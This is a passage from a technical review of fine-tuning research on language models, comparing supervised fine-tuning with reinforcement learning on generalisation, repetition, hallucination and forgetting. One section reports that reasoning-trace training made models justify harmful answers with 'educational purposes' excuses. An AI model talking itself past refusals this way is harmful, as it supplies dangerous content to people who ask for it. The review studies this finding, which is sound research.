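Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after training on 400 examples repeated 128 times as it did after training on 51,200 examples seen once. The gains from repetition stopped at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training data. Qwen3-4B reached that point sooner than the other models, and its scores then declined. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate for single-pass training, so that choice did not favour repetition. As with InstructGPT and LIMA, the loss on held-out text got worse while the answers improved.

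Much of the benefit of repeated passes may come from the model learning to finish its answers. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, and 89% after 32 passes. A model that finishes a quarter of its answers can't score much above 25%, however good its mathematics. Luo and colleagues cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, so unfinished answers may also explain some of the losses they found.

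Fine-tuning on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. After 16 passes, the wrong traces led to a score of 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% for the correct ones. This again suggests that the models were learning how to work through a long solution more than any particular mathematics.

By contrast, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that repetition during pretraining does systematic damage. Repetition during fine-tuning may also cause harm that appears later. Kopiczko and colleagues tested their models' reasoning as soon as training ended, but developers often train a model again on other data.

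Sheikh looked at what happens then, using LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy of the model, the drilled model, saw 579 solutions about eight times each. A second saw 4,480 solutions once each. A third saw the same 579 problems as the drilled model, just as often, but with a new solution each time. All three then continued training the same adapter on everyday instructions that had nothing to do with mathematics. These are their scores on 221 competition problems, always with the model made to reason first:

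| Reasoning training | Before the instructions | After one ordinary epoch | After a short, harsh run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions, about 8 times | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| More problems, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

The harsh run used only 640 instructions but tripled the learning rate to magnify any differences. On AIME, the model trained repeatedly on the same solutions fell from 69.9% to 22.0%, while the model trained on each solution once went from 69.5% to 70.8%. Because this run was a deliberate stress test, the ordinary epoch is a better guide to what a developer might lose. The third model trained on the same few problems without harm, so the damage must come from repeating the same text.

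The drilled model still had its mathematical ability. Five more training steps on reasoning closed 98% of the gap caused by the harsh run. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new adapter prevented the loss in the ordinary epoch, but only part of it in the harsh run. Replacing 6.25% of the instructions with the original solutions also helped.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since the extra loss in the harsh test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across different sets of solutions and repeated runs. Sheikh also trained a skill the model already had, and the fine-tuned model's AIME score was below the untrained model's 75.8% even before the instructions. s1 and LIMO trained all the weights and raised their models' scores, so those models may behave differently.

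The two studies are compatible, because repetition can help a model adopt long reasoning and still leave that reasoning easier to disrupt. Nobody has yet applied the second study's later training to the models from the first study that were trained with heavy repetition.

### High scores before reinforcement learning

The next stage is often reinforcement learning on more mathematics, which developers usually start from the fine-tuned model with the best score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion weights to see whether this works. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

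Too many passes over the same data were one cause of the mismatch. Eight passes scored higher than two after fine-tuning but lower after reinforcement learning. Some repetition still helped, since two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them at both stages. Training only on the shortest traces also raised scores quickly but often led to a worse final result than training on a mixture of lengths. Fine-tuning greatly improved Qwen3-4B's score, but the result after reinforcement learning was no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

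On GSM8K, longer fine-tuning reduced the number of problems a model solved at least once in many attempts, which would leave reinforcement learning fewer right answers to reward. Kang and colleagues therefore tried using the share of problems solved within 64 attempts to predict how models would rank after reinforcement learning. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which equals 1 when the predicted and actual orders match perfectly. When they varied the number of examples and passes for Llama3-8B, the correlation was 0.75 for the ordinary score and 0.95 for the 64-attempt score. When they varied the choice of traces instead, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.94.

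The loss on held-out traces predicted almost as well in the first case, at 0.94. But it can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of traces, because part of the loss then reflects how much the held-out text differs from each model's training set.

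## GeneralPoints: does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

The mathematics experiments tested models on the same kind of work, often at a higher level. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) made its tests harder in another way, by changing the rules of a card game and a navigation task while leaving the work roughly the same. Its title soon became the usual summary of how supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ.

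### One hand under two rules

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to make 24 from their numbers, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of these cards. The prompt states the rule each time.

Take a hand with an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. Under the training rule, one solution is

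3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24

Under the test rule, the same pattern gives 3 × 13 − 6 × 1 = 33. A correct answer is now

(13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24

A model can fail here by ignoring the new rule and still counting the king as 10, or by correctly counting it as 13 but failing to find a solution with a number it never worked with in training.

The navigation task, V-IRL, gives the model written directions through real city streets. In training, the model turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northwest", but in the test it must use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both GeneralPoints and V-IRL come in a text version and a version with images.

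Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model from Meta that accepts text and images. They first trained it on each task with supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning on correct answers or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal computation for each. In the card game, the model could try each hand up to five times during RL, and a program reported whether each attempt was right. The model earned 5 points for a correct formula. It lost 1 point for a legal formula with the wrong total, 2 for one with numbers that weren't on the cards, and 3 for any other illegal formula.

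These are the scores under the changed rules, in percent:

| Task | Measure | After the first round | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Hands solved | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | Hands solved | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Correct steps | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Correct steps | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More fine-tuning lowered every score, while RL raised them all. In Chu and colleagues' curves for the trained rules, fine-tuning generally kept up with RL. The exception was the card game with images, where none of ten further fine-tuning runs with other settings rose steadily beyond 30%.

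The RL model did better than the supervised model under the new rules, but it still failed on 85% of the text hands, even with five attempts at each. In navigation with images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under either rule. With 45% accuracy per step, a ten-step route would succeed about 0.03% of the time.

Chu and colleagues also changed how the tasks looked but kept the rules. After training on black suits only, RL raised the share of red-suit hands solved from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised success on routes in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so the number completed rose from 3 to 14 with RL and fell from 3 to 2 with fine-tuning.

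### Reinforcement learning needs a supervised start

When Chu and colleagues skipped the first supervised round, every RL run on the card game failed. The untuned model wrote long, rambling answers. In one case it started writing a Python program to search for a solution and ran out of space. The scoring program could not find a formula in such answers, so RL had no successful answers to reinforce.

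Too much fine-tuning was also a problem. In another experiment, RL started from a navigation model that had overfitted to compass directions and got under 1% of steps right with the new commands. RL could not repair the model, which still answered "northwest" when told to choose between left and right.

RL's gain also depended on how many attempts it allowed per hand. With equal computation, accuracy under the changed card rule rose by 0.5 points with one attempt and by 6.0 with ten. Most of the fine-tuning data contained a single correct answer per hand, so the RL model's advantage might have come from more practice at recovering from mistakes. To test this, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sequences that included wrong attempts and the program's feedback. Its score under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of supervised fine-tuning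 and not from the data. But these sequences all used the same rule, so the test does not show what a model would learn from data with several rules.

In the paper's sample prompts for the changed card rule, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 in the opening but still as 10 in a line about the output format. Other details in these samples don't match either, so this may be only a slip in the figure. If the real test prompts contained the same line, they were contradictory, and that would explain part of the low score for both methods.

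### From mathematics to other tasks

GeneralPoints is a card game, which is very unlike ordinary use. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for the same difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning in models trained on mathematics. They tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that gains from RL usually transferred to other tasks, while fine-tuned models often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Because the published models differ in many ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base.

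They trained it on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote reasoning traces, and they kept those with correct answers. For RL they used GRPO, a method that most of the later studies in this debate also use. It samples a group of answers to each problem, scores them and computes for each answer

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

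where r is the answer's score. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If two of eight answers are right and score 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The average scores on three groups of four tests were:

| Tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
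| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Fine-tuning transferred well to some reasoning tasks, and on planning problems it scored higher than RL (68.6% against 65.4%). But it lowered the programming score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while RL raised it to 40.6%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, fine-tuning lowered the score from 69.2% to 42.3%.

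Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index. For each test they divide the change in score by the base model's score, average these relative gains within a group, and compare groups:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

For the tests that need little reasoning, the fine-tuned model's index is 100 × (−0.65) / 1.57, or about −41, and the RL model's is +29. Dividing by the base score gives great weight to tests where the base model did badly. Nearly nine-tenths of the RL model's +29 comes from one conversational question-answering test, where its score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. On IFEval it gained less than a point. The evidence that RL avoided damage is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on mathematics improved its performance on everyday tasks.

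One likely cause of the damage is that the fine-tuned model learned to deliberate at length even on tasks that don't need it. Huan and colleagues asked both models for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked lower. The RL model's answer had 14 such tokens, including the brackets, while the fine-tuned model's had 158, including "Wait" six times.

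### What varied rules and worked reasoning change

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card experiment with two text models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban moves are always called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompt renames them, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

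Lin and colleagues suspected that the models had stopped using the instructions. If every training prompt contains the same rule, a model can reach a low loss without using it, much as BERT did well on MNLI by relying on word overlap. To test this, they built fake environments, where the prompt gives a new rule but the program scores answers by the rule from training, so a model that follows its instructions should fail.

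After fine-tuning on correct moves alone, Qwen solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, none of those with renamed moves, and 93% in the fake environment. It could still solve the puzzles but did not use the new names. Llama showed the same pattern in the card game, scoring 71% under the trained rule and 68% in the fake environment. Qwen's failures in the card game need another explanation, since it scored only 1% in the fake environment.

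The remedy was to vary the rule in training. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues renamed the moves with random words in every example. For the card game, they used several values for the face cards, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning, alone and in combination with varied rules. The table gives Llama's success in the card game, in percent:

| Training | Trained rule (all 10) | All 5 | All 7 | All 12 | 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
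|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 72 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 93 | 83 | 86 | 18 |
| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 23 |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 92 | 87 | 83 | 72 | 76 | 37 |

Varied prompts resolve only some of the failures that Chu and colleagues reported, although Lin and colleagues write that they effectively resolve them. In Sokoban, varied prompts raised Qwen's success with renamed moves from zero to between 84% and 92%. In the card game, they help only when the face cards take small values. When the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, varied rules raised Llama's success from 0% to 6% and Qwen's from 6% to 7%. The models had learned to read the rule but could not calculate with numbers above 10. With worked reasoning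 and no varied rules, both models reached 86% on this test.

The original test combined two difficulties, a new instruction and unfamiliar numbers, and each had its own remedy. Neither remedy changed the cross-entropy loss, which contradicts the conclusion that the failure was inherent to supervised fine-tuning.

The comparison with RL is less even than it looks in the table. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RL on the same games, sampled 16 answers per problem from it, and kept the correct ones as the worked reasoning for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models therefore learned from reasoning that RL had already improved. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

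### Matching the number of solutions

RL also usually trains on more solutions per problem. GRPO might sample eight answers to each problem, while a typical fine-tuning set has one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and twelve other reasoning tasks, from science to planning.

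RL raised the average on the twelve tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem matched RL in mathematics but scored lower on other tasks. Solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model transferred better than those from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture with 70% from the RL-trained model worked best.

Hou and colleagues then matched the data to RL in three ways:

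| What they matched | Training solutions | Result outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than one solution for every problem |
| Correct solutions per problem | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| All solutions per problem, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About equal to RL |

Adding the 138,000 solutions helped even though most of them ended in a wrong answer. Hou and colleagues suggest that such solutions still contain many correct steps. This agrees with the earlier finding that traces with wrong answers can work as well as correct ones.

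With the full number of solutions, fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was an even split, which roughly tied with RL at 42.6 to 42.5. Fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3-14B alone scored 39.7. As in the card game, the data that let fine-tuning catch up with RL came largely from a model that RL had already trained.

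Hou and colleagues had a language model label the method used in each solution to see what the extra solutions added. It found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often on other tasks and solved more questions with them. The paper also proves a version of this for a one-layer network when each problem has K correct methods. RL learns all K equally, because every correct answer gets the same reward. Fine-tuning copies the frequencies in its data, so it can fail on a new problem that requires a method making up 1/K or less of that data. The proof makes strong assumptions, such as that the network already links each clue in a problem to the right answer, so it illustrates the explanation more than it confirms it.

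Some of the scores in this study seem to reflect answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly have ten options, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7% and the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% suggests that the grading program often found no answer in the expected format. This test accounts for 3 of the 10 points by which RL raised the average. Answering in the right format is useful, but a much smaller achievement than transferring a method of reasoning.

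### Twenty thousand traces, eight times over

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, mostly left RL aside and asked when fine-tuning on mathematics improves other abilities. They trained Qwen3 base models on 20,480 problems with long traces from Qwen3-32B, all of which reached correct answers. Training ran for eight epochs of 80 steps each.

After one epoch, the results were much like those of Huan and colleagues. Mathematics had improved a great deal, other reasoning had improved little on some tests, and instruction following had got worse. With more training, several of these scores recovered and then passed the base model's level. Answer length did the opposite, rising sharply at first and then falling. Early in training, the models kept returning to unproductive approaches, but later they checked their work more effectively and finished sooner.

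The recovery depended on training on the same traces repeatedly. With 640 steps of 32 examples each, eight passes over 2,500 traces gave 59.9% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over all 20,000. Kopiczko and colleagues had found the same advantage for repetition. Eight passes over the full set, with larger batches, raised the score to 63.3%. Clear overfitting appeared only when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 epochs.

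They also compared four kinds of training data. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight epochs, in percent:

| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same answers without the thinking | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
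| Human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Traces from a number game | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on long traces raised the score on GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3% and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 37.5% to 55.1%, although all the training problems were mathematical. The human solutions covered the same problems but were short and sometimes skipped steps. Training on them lowered every score in the table, and the LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4%. Someone who trained only on the human solutions could easily conclude that supervised fine-tuning doesn't generalise.

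In Countdown, the number game in the last row, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in GeneralPoints. Traces from it contain almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, but they show a model trying combinations, abandoning them and checking results. Training on these traces nearly tripled the AIME score and also helped with programming and science. Chu and colleagues had trained on bare answers to almost the same game, and their model failed when the king was given a new value.

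Training on the game didn't always improve performance on other tasks. It slightly lowered the IFEval score. On InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, it raised the LiveCodeBench score from 17.6% to 22.1%, but the MATH-500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough mathematical knowledge before a general habit of searching and checking becomes useful.

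The gains also depended on model size. With the full set of mathematics traces, Qwen3-14B improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion-weight models improved less, and the 1.7-billion-weight model gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics. The smallest model's answers also stayed long. Luo and colleagues had described the same failure in small models.

These results change how one should read the controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues, which used the same base model and teacher. Short training probably explains part of their fine-tuned model's poor results, but the testing method may also contribute. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented information, fine-tuning lowered their model's score from 35.7% to 2.3%. In the study by Ren and colleagues, it raised the score from 54.7% to 72.8%, or to 75.2% after a single pass with small batches. So large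 a gap between such similar models is hard to explain by training length alone.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model with the same problems, batch size, answer length and number of updates. The fine-tuned model scored higher on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that fine-tuning is better, because they did not match the total computation and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. The fine-tuned model also learned from a teacher more than twice its size, while the GRPO model had only the correct answers.

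### Reasoning that weakens refusals

The same training made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested three base models on HEx-PHI, a collection of such requests, and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies. After training on the long mathematics traces, all three gave harmful answers substantially more often. Training on the same answers with the thinking removed produced a much smaller increase. Because the problems and final solutions were identical in both cases, the reasoning in the traces must have caused most of the difference.

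Before training, the models often refused in a sentence. Afterwards they tended to begin with a warning, justify answering by reasoning that the request might be for educational purposes, and then supply the details. A program that looked for such excuses found them in 67.3% of responses after training on long traces, 31.0% after training without the thinking and 6.3% before any training. Across checkpoints trained on long traces, the share of responses with excuses and the share of harmful answers had a correlation of 0.979. That alone doesn't show that the excuses lead to the harm, since both could depend on the amount of training.

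Ren and colleagues suggest that this is a kind of generalisation, in which the traces teach a model to keep looking for a way past every obstacle, including refusals. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the gains on other tasks, which also seem to come from persistence and checking. The experiment used base models without the safety training that a released chatbot would receive, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain in a finished product.

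### Where reinforcement learning still leads

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found a consistent advantage for RL on another kind of unfamiliar test, compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts. In SCAN, one of their benchmarks, the command "jump twice and turn left" becomes the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. A model may have seen "jump twice" and "turn left" in training but never together, or it may have to produce much longer sequences than any in its training data.

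Another experiment compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, on eight tests from four benchmarks, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The RL training again began with a supervised stage. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, RL did better in all 16 comparisons, by 0.3 to 6.6 points. The largest gain was on longer SCAN sequences, where Llama scored 18.5% with RL and 11.9% with supervised fine-tuning. When the fine-tuned models made mistakes, they were more likely than the RL models to reproduce fragments common in the training answers.

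Much of RL's lead disappeared when the models had several tries. On the long SCAN sequences, with one guess, Llama scored 11.0% after fine-tuning and 18.6% after RL, but with ten guesses both versions scored 23.8%. RL had mostly made the model more likely to give a correct answer first, and the fine-tuned model could already produce nearly as many correct answers when given more tries. Fu and Liu did not test worked reasoning or more varied demonstrations, the changes that had closed the gap between fine-tuning and RL in the card game.

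Another explanation for RL's advantage also concerns data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes part of it to an automatic choice of problems. In GRPO, if all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, each score equals the mean and every A is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Ordinary fine-tuning learns from every example, however easy or hopeless, unless someone filters the dataset first. (Other researchers look for the cause in the gradient of the loss itself.)

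The original result still holds under the conditions Chu and colleagues tested. A model fine-tuned for a long time on bare answers under one unchanging rule will often ignore a new rule, and a model trained with RL from a suitable starting point is less likely to do so. But "SFT memorizes" is wrong as a general claim about supervised fine-tuning, because training with the same loss produced broad transfer when the data contained varied rules or good reasoning and the model was capable enough.

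It is less clear whether supervised fine-tuning can do without RL. Training on varied rules fixed the failure on renamed Sokoban moves with answers from an ordinary search program. But the worked reasoning for the card game and most of the best mathematics solutions came from models that the researchers had themselves trained with RL, and the human-written solutions in the study by Ren and colleagues did harm. So far, these experiments show that supervised fine-tuning can pass on reasoning that transfers well, but RL often had to produce that reasoning first. Jiang and colleagues found that a growing share of the applied studies they surveyed from 2023 to 2025 combined the two methods.

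## Unfamiliar facts and lost skills

Gudibande and colleagues had warned that training a model on facts it doesn't know, such as the birthplace of an obscure footballer, may teach it to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions. (A hallucination is a false answer that a model presents as fact.)

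### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

They took questions such as "Where is Paris located?" from a dataset based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S base model on them. To find out what the model already knew, they first asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. These answers sorted the questions into four groups:

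| Group | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

The sorting seems sound, since even after fine-tuning the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

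Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its validation score peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it could reproduce most of the known training answers but few of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it could reproduce all the training answers, but its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. None of the test facts appeared in the training data, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

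A simple formula described most of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / training examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / training examples)

If half of the training set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the run with that mix, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

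Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference when training stopped early, but clearly helped after 50 epochs. Early stopping therefore avoids most of the harm, at least in an experiment with one task. It is harder to use when a training set covers many tasks with different best stopping points.

The researchers also trained on one group at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with early stopping and after 50 epochs:

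| Training facts | All questions, early | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known, early | Highly known, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of training on facts it didn't know, the model failed on nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before. The most useful training facts were the ones it maybe knew, because they improved its answers to other questions of that kind. This is some evidence against a strong reading of the LIMA hypothesis, since all four training sets taught the same format, but the model could use its knowledge better after training on some than on others.

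The damage also spread to types of question absent from the training data, though the effect there was less than half as large. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the drop in accuracy. With half the training answers replaced, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. But it answered only 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so it also withheld some answers it would have got right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

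### Guessing or interference

Gekhman and colleagues used only one model and thought it had learned a habit of giving answers with no basis in its knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but explained it differently.

In one experiment, a model was trained on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Its accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set had no unknown facts.

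If the damage came from a habit of guessing, any unfamiliar fact should cause it. If the network was running out of capacity, the damage should depend on the number of new facts. A third possible cause was interference, where learning about one name changes the answers for similar names. To compare these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

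After the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on the held-out facts was 39 points below its peak. When the names were codes, the drop was never more than 4 points, although the model learned those facts just as completely. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the researchers replaced parts of the names with pieces of code. The drop was larger when the names looked more like real ones, rising from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures and 10.3 for full names.

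A simple model of memory shows why resemblance would matter. Suppose the network represents each place by a list of numbers, k, and reads the country from it. One training step on a new place changes the score of any country y for an old place by

change = η × a_y × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, a_y is the push that the new fact gives to country y, and the dot product is large when the two lists are similar. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. A code has little in common with "Milan", so the same push has almost no effect there.

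The experiment is good evidence that the network had not simply run out of capacity. It is weaker evidence against guessing, because a model could learn to guess about places with ordinary names but not about codes.

The harm from fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts depends on how they are mixed with familiar ones, as well as on their number. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They made some of these people familiar to a small Qwen model through continued pretraining. When the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as the university, covered only unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Even a few unfamiliar facts did severe damage if they were the only examples of their attribute,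 but they did much less when the training set also had familiar examples of it.

As the damage grew, the network's attention to the person's name fell, and it relied more on the rest of the question. Adding a small number of familiar facts at the end of training restored that attention and much of the lost accuracy.

A model trained on a new fact can also apply it in unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) tested this with 1,320 unusual texts. The probability a model assigned to a text's key word before training predicted how strongly that word later affected its output in unrelated contexts. Two remedies, adding intermediate text and discarding some of the weight updates, reduced this effect by 50% to 95%.

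### What is lost at a similar gain

Fine-tuning can also damage whole skills. In 2018, Howard and Ruder blamed catastrophic forgetting for some of their difficulties, but they measured performance only on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measured both the gain on a new task and the average drop on others.

They trained models to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or play Countdown. For supervised fine-tuning, a 70-billion-weight Llama model wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only correct ones. For RL they used GRPO. The other tests included competition mathematics and safety. These are the results in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement:

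| Model | New task | Gain, SFT | Gain, RL | Drop elsewhere, SFT | Drop elsewhere, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

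Supervised fine-tuning gained more than RL on instruction following, so that comparison is slightly biased against it. On Countdown, RL gained more than twice as much as supervised fine-tuning and lost nothing.

Some of the losses probably reflect a changed way of responding more than missing knowledge. After fine-tuning on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. A model that treated every request as an arithmetic puzzle would get this score even if it had lost no knowledge. Sheikh's drilled model likewise recovered nearly all its mathematical ability after five training steps.

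Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a Qwen vision-language model on seven tasks in a row. By the end, its score on the first task, science questions, had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% with supervised fine-tuning and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general test not used in training, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with supervised fine-tuning but rose to 48.3% with GRPO. Training on all seven tasks together also lowered the MMLU-Pro score, to 33.2%, so learning the tasks one after another was not the main cause of the drop.

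These gains also differed, with supervised fine-tuning reaching 62.2% on questions about medical images and GRPO only 41.3%. RL didn't always protect the old skills, since another RL method, ReMax, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times higher than RL did.

The fairest of the three comparisons comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model with different settings, then compared the versions from each method that best combined old and new skills. At the same score on the new task, RL kept more of the old skills than supervised fine-tuning did. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses in old skills.

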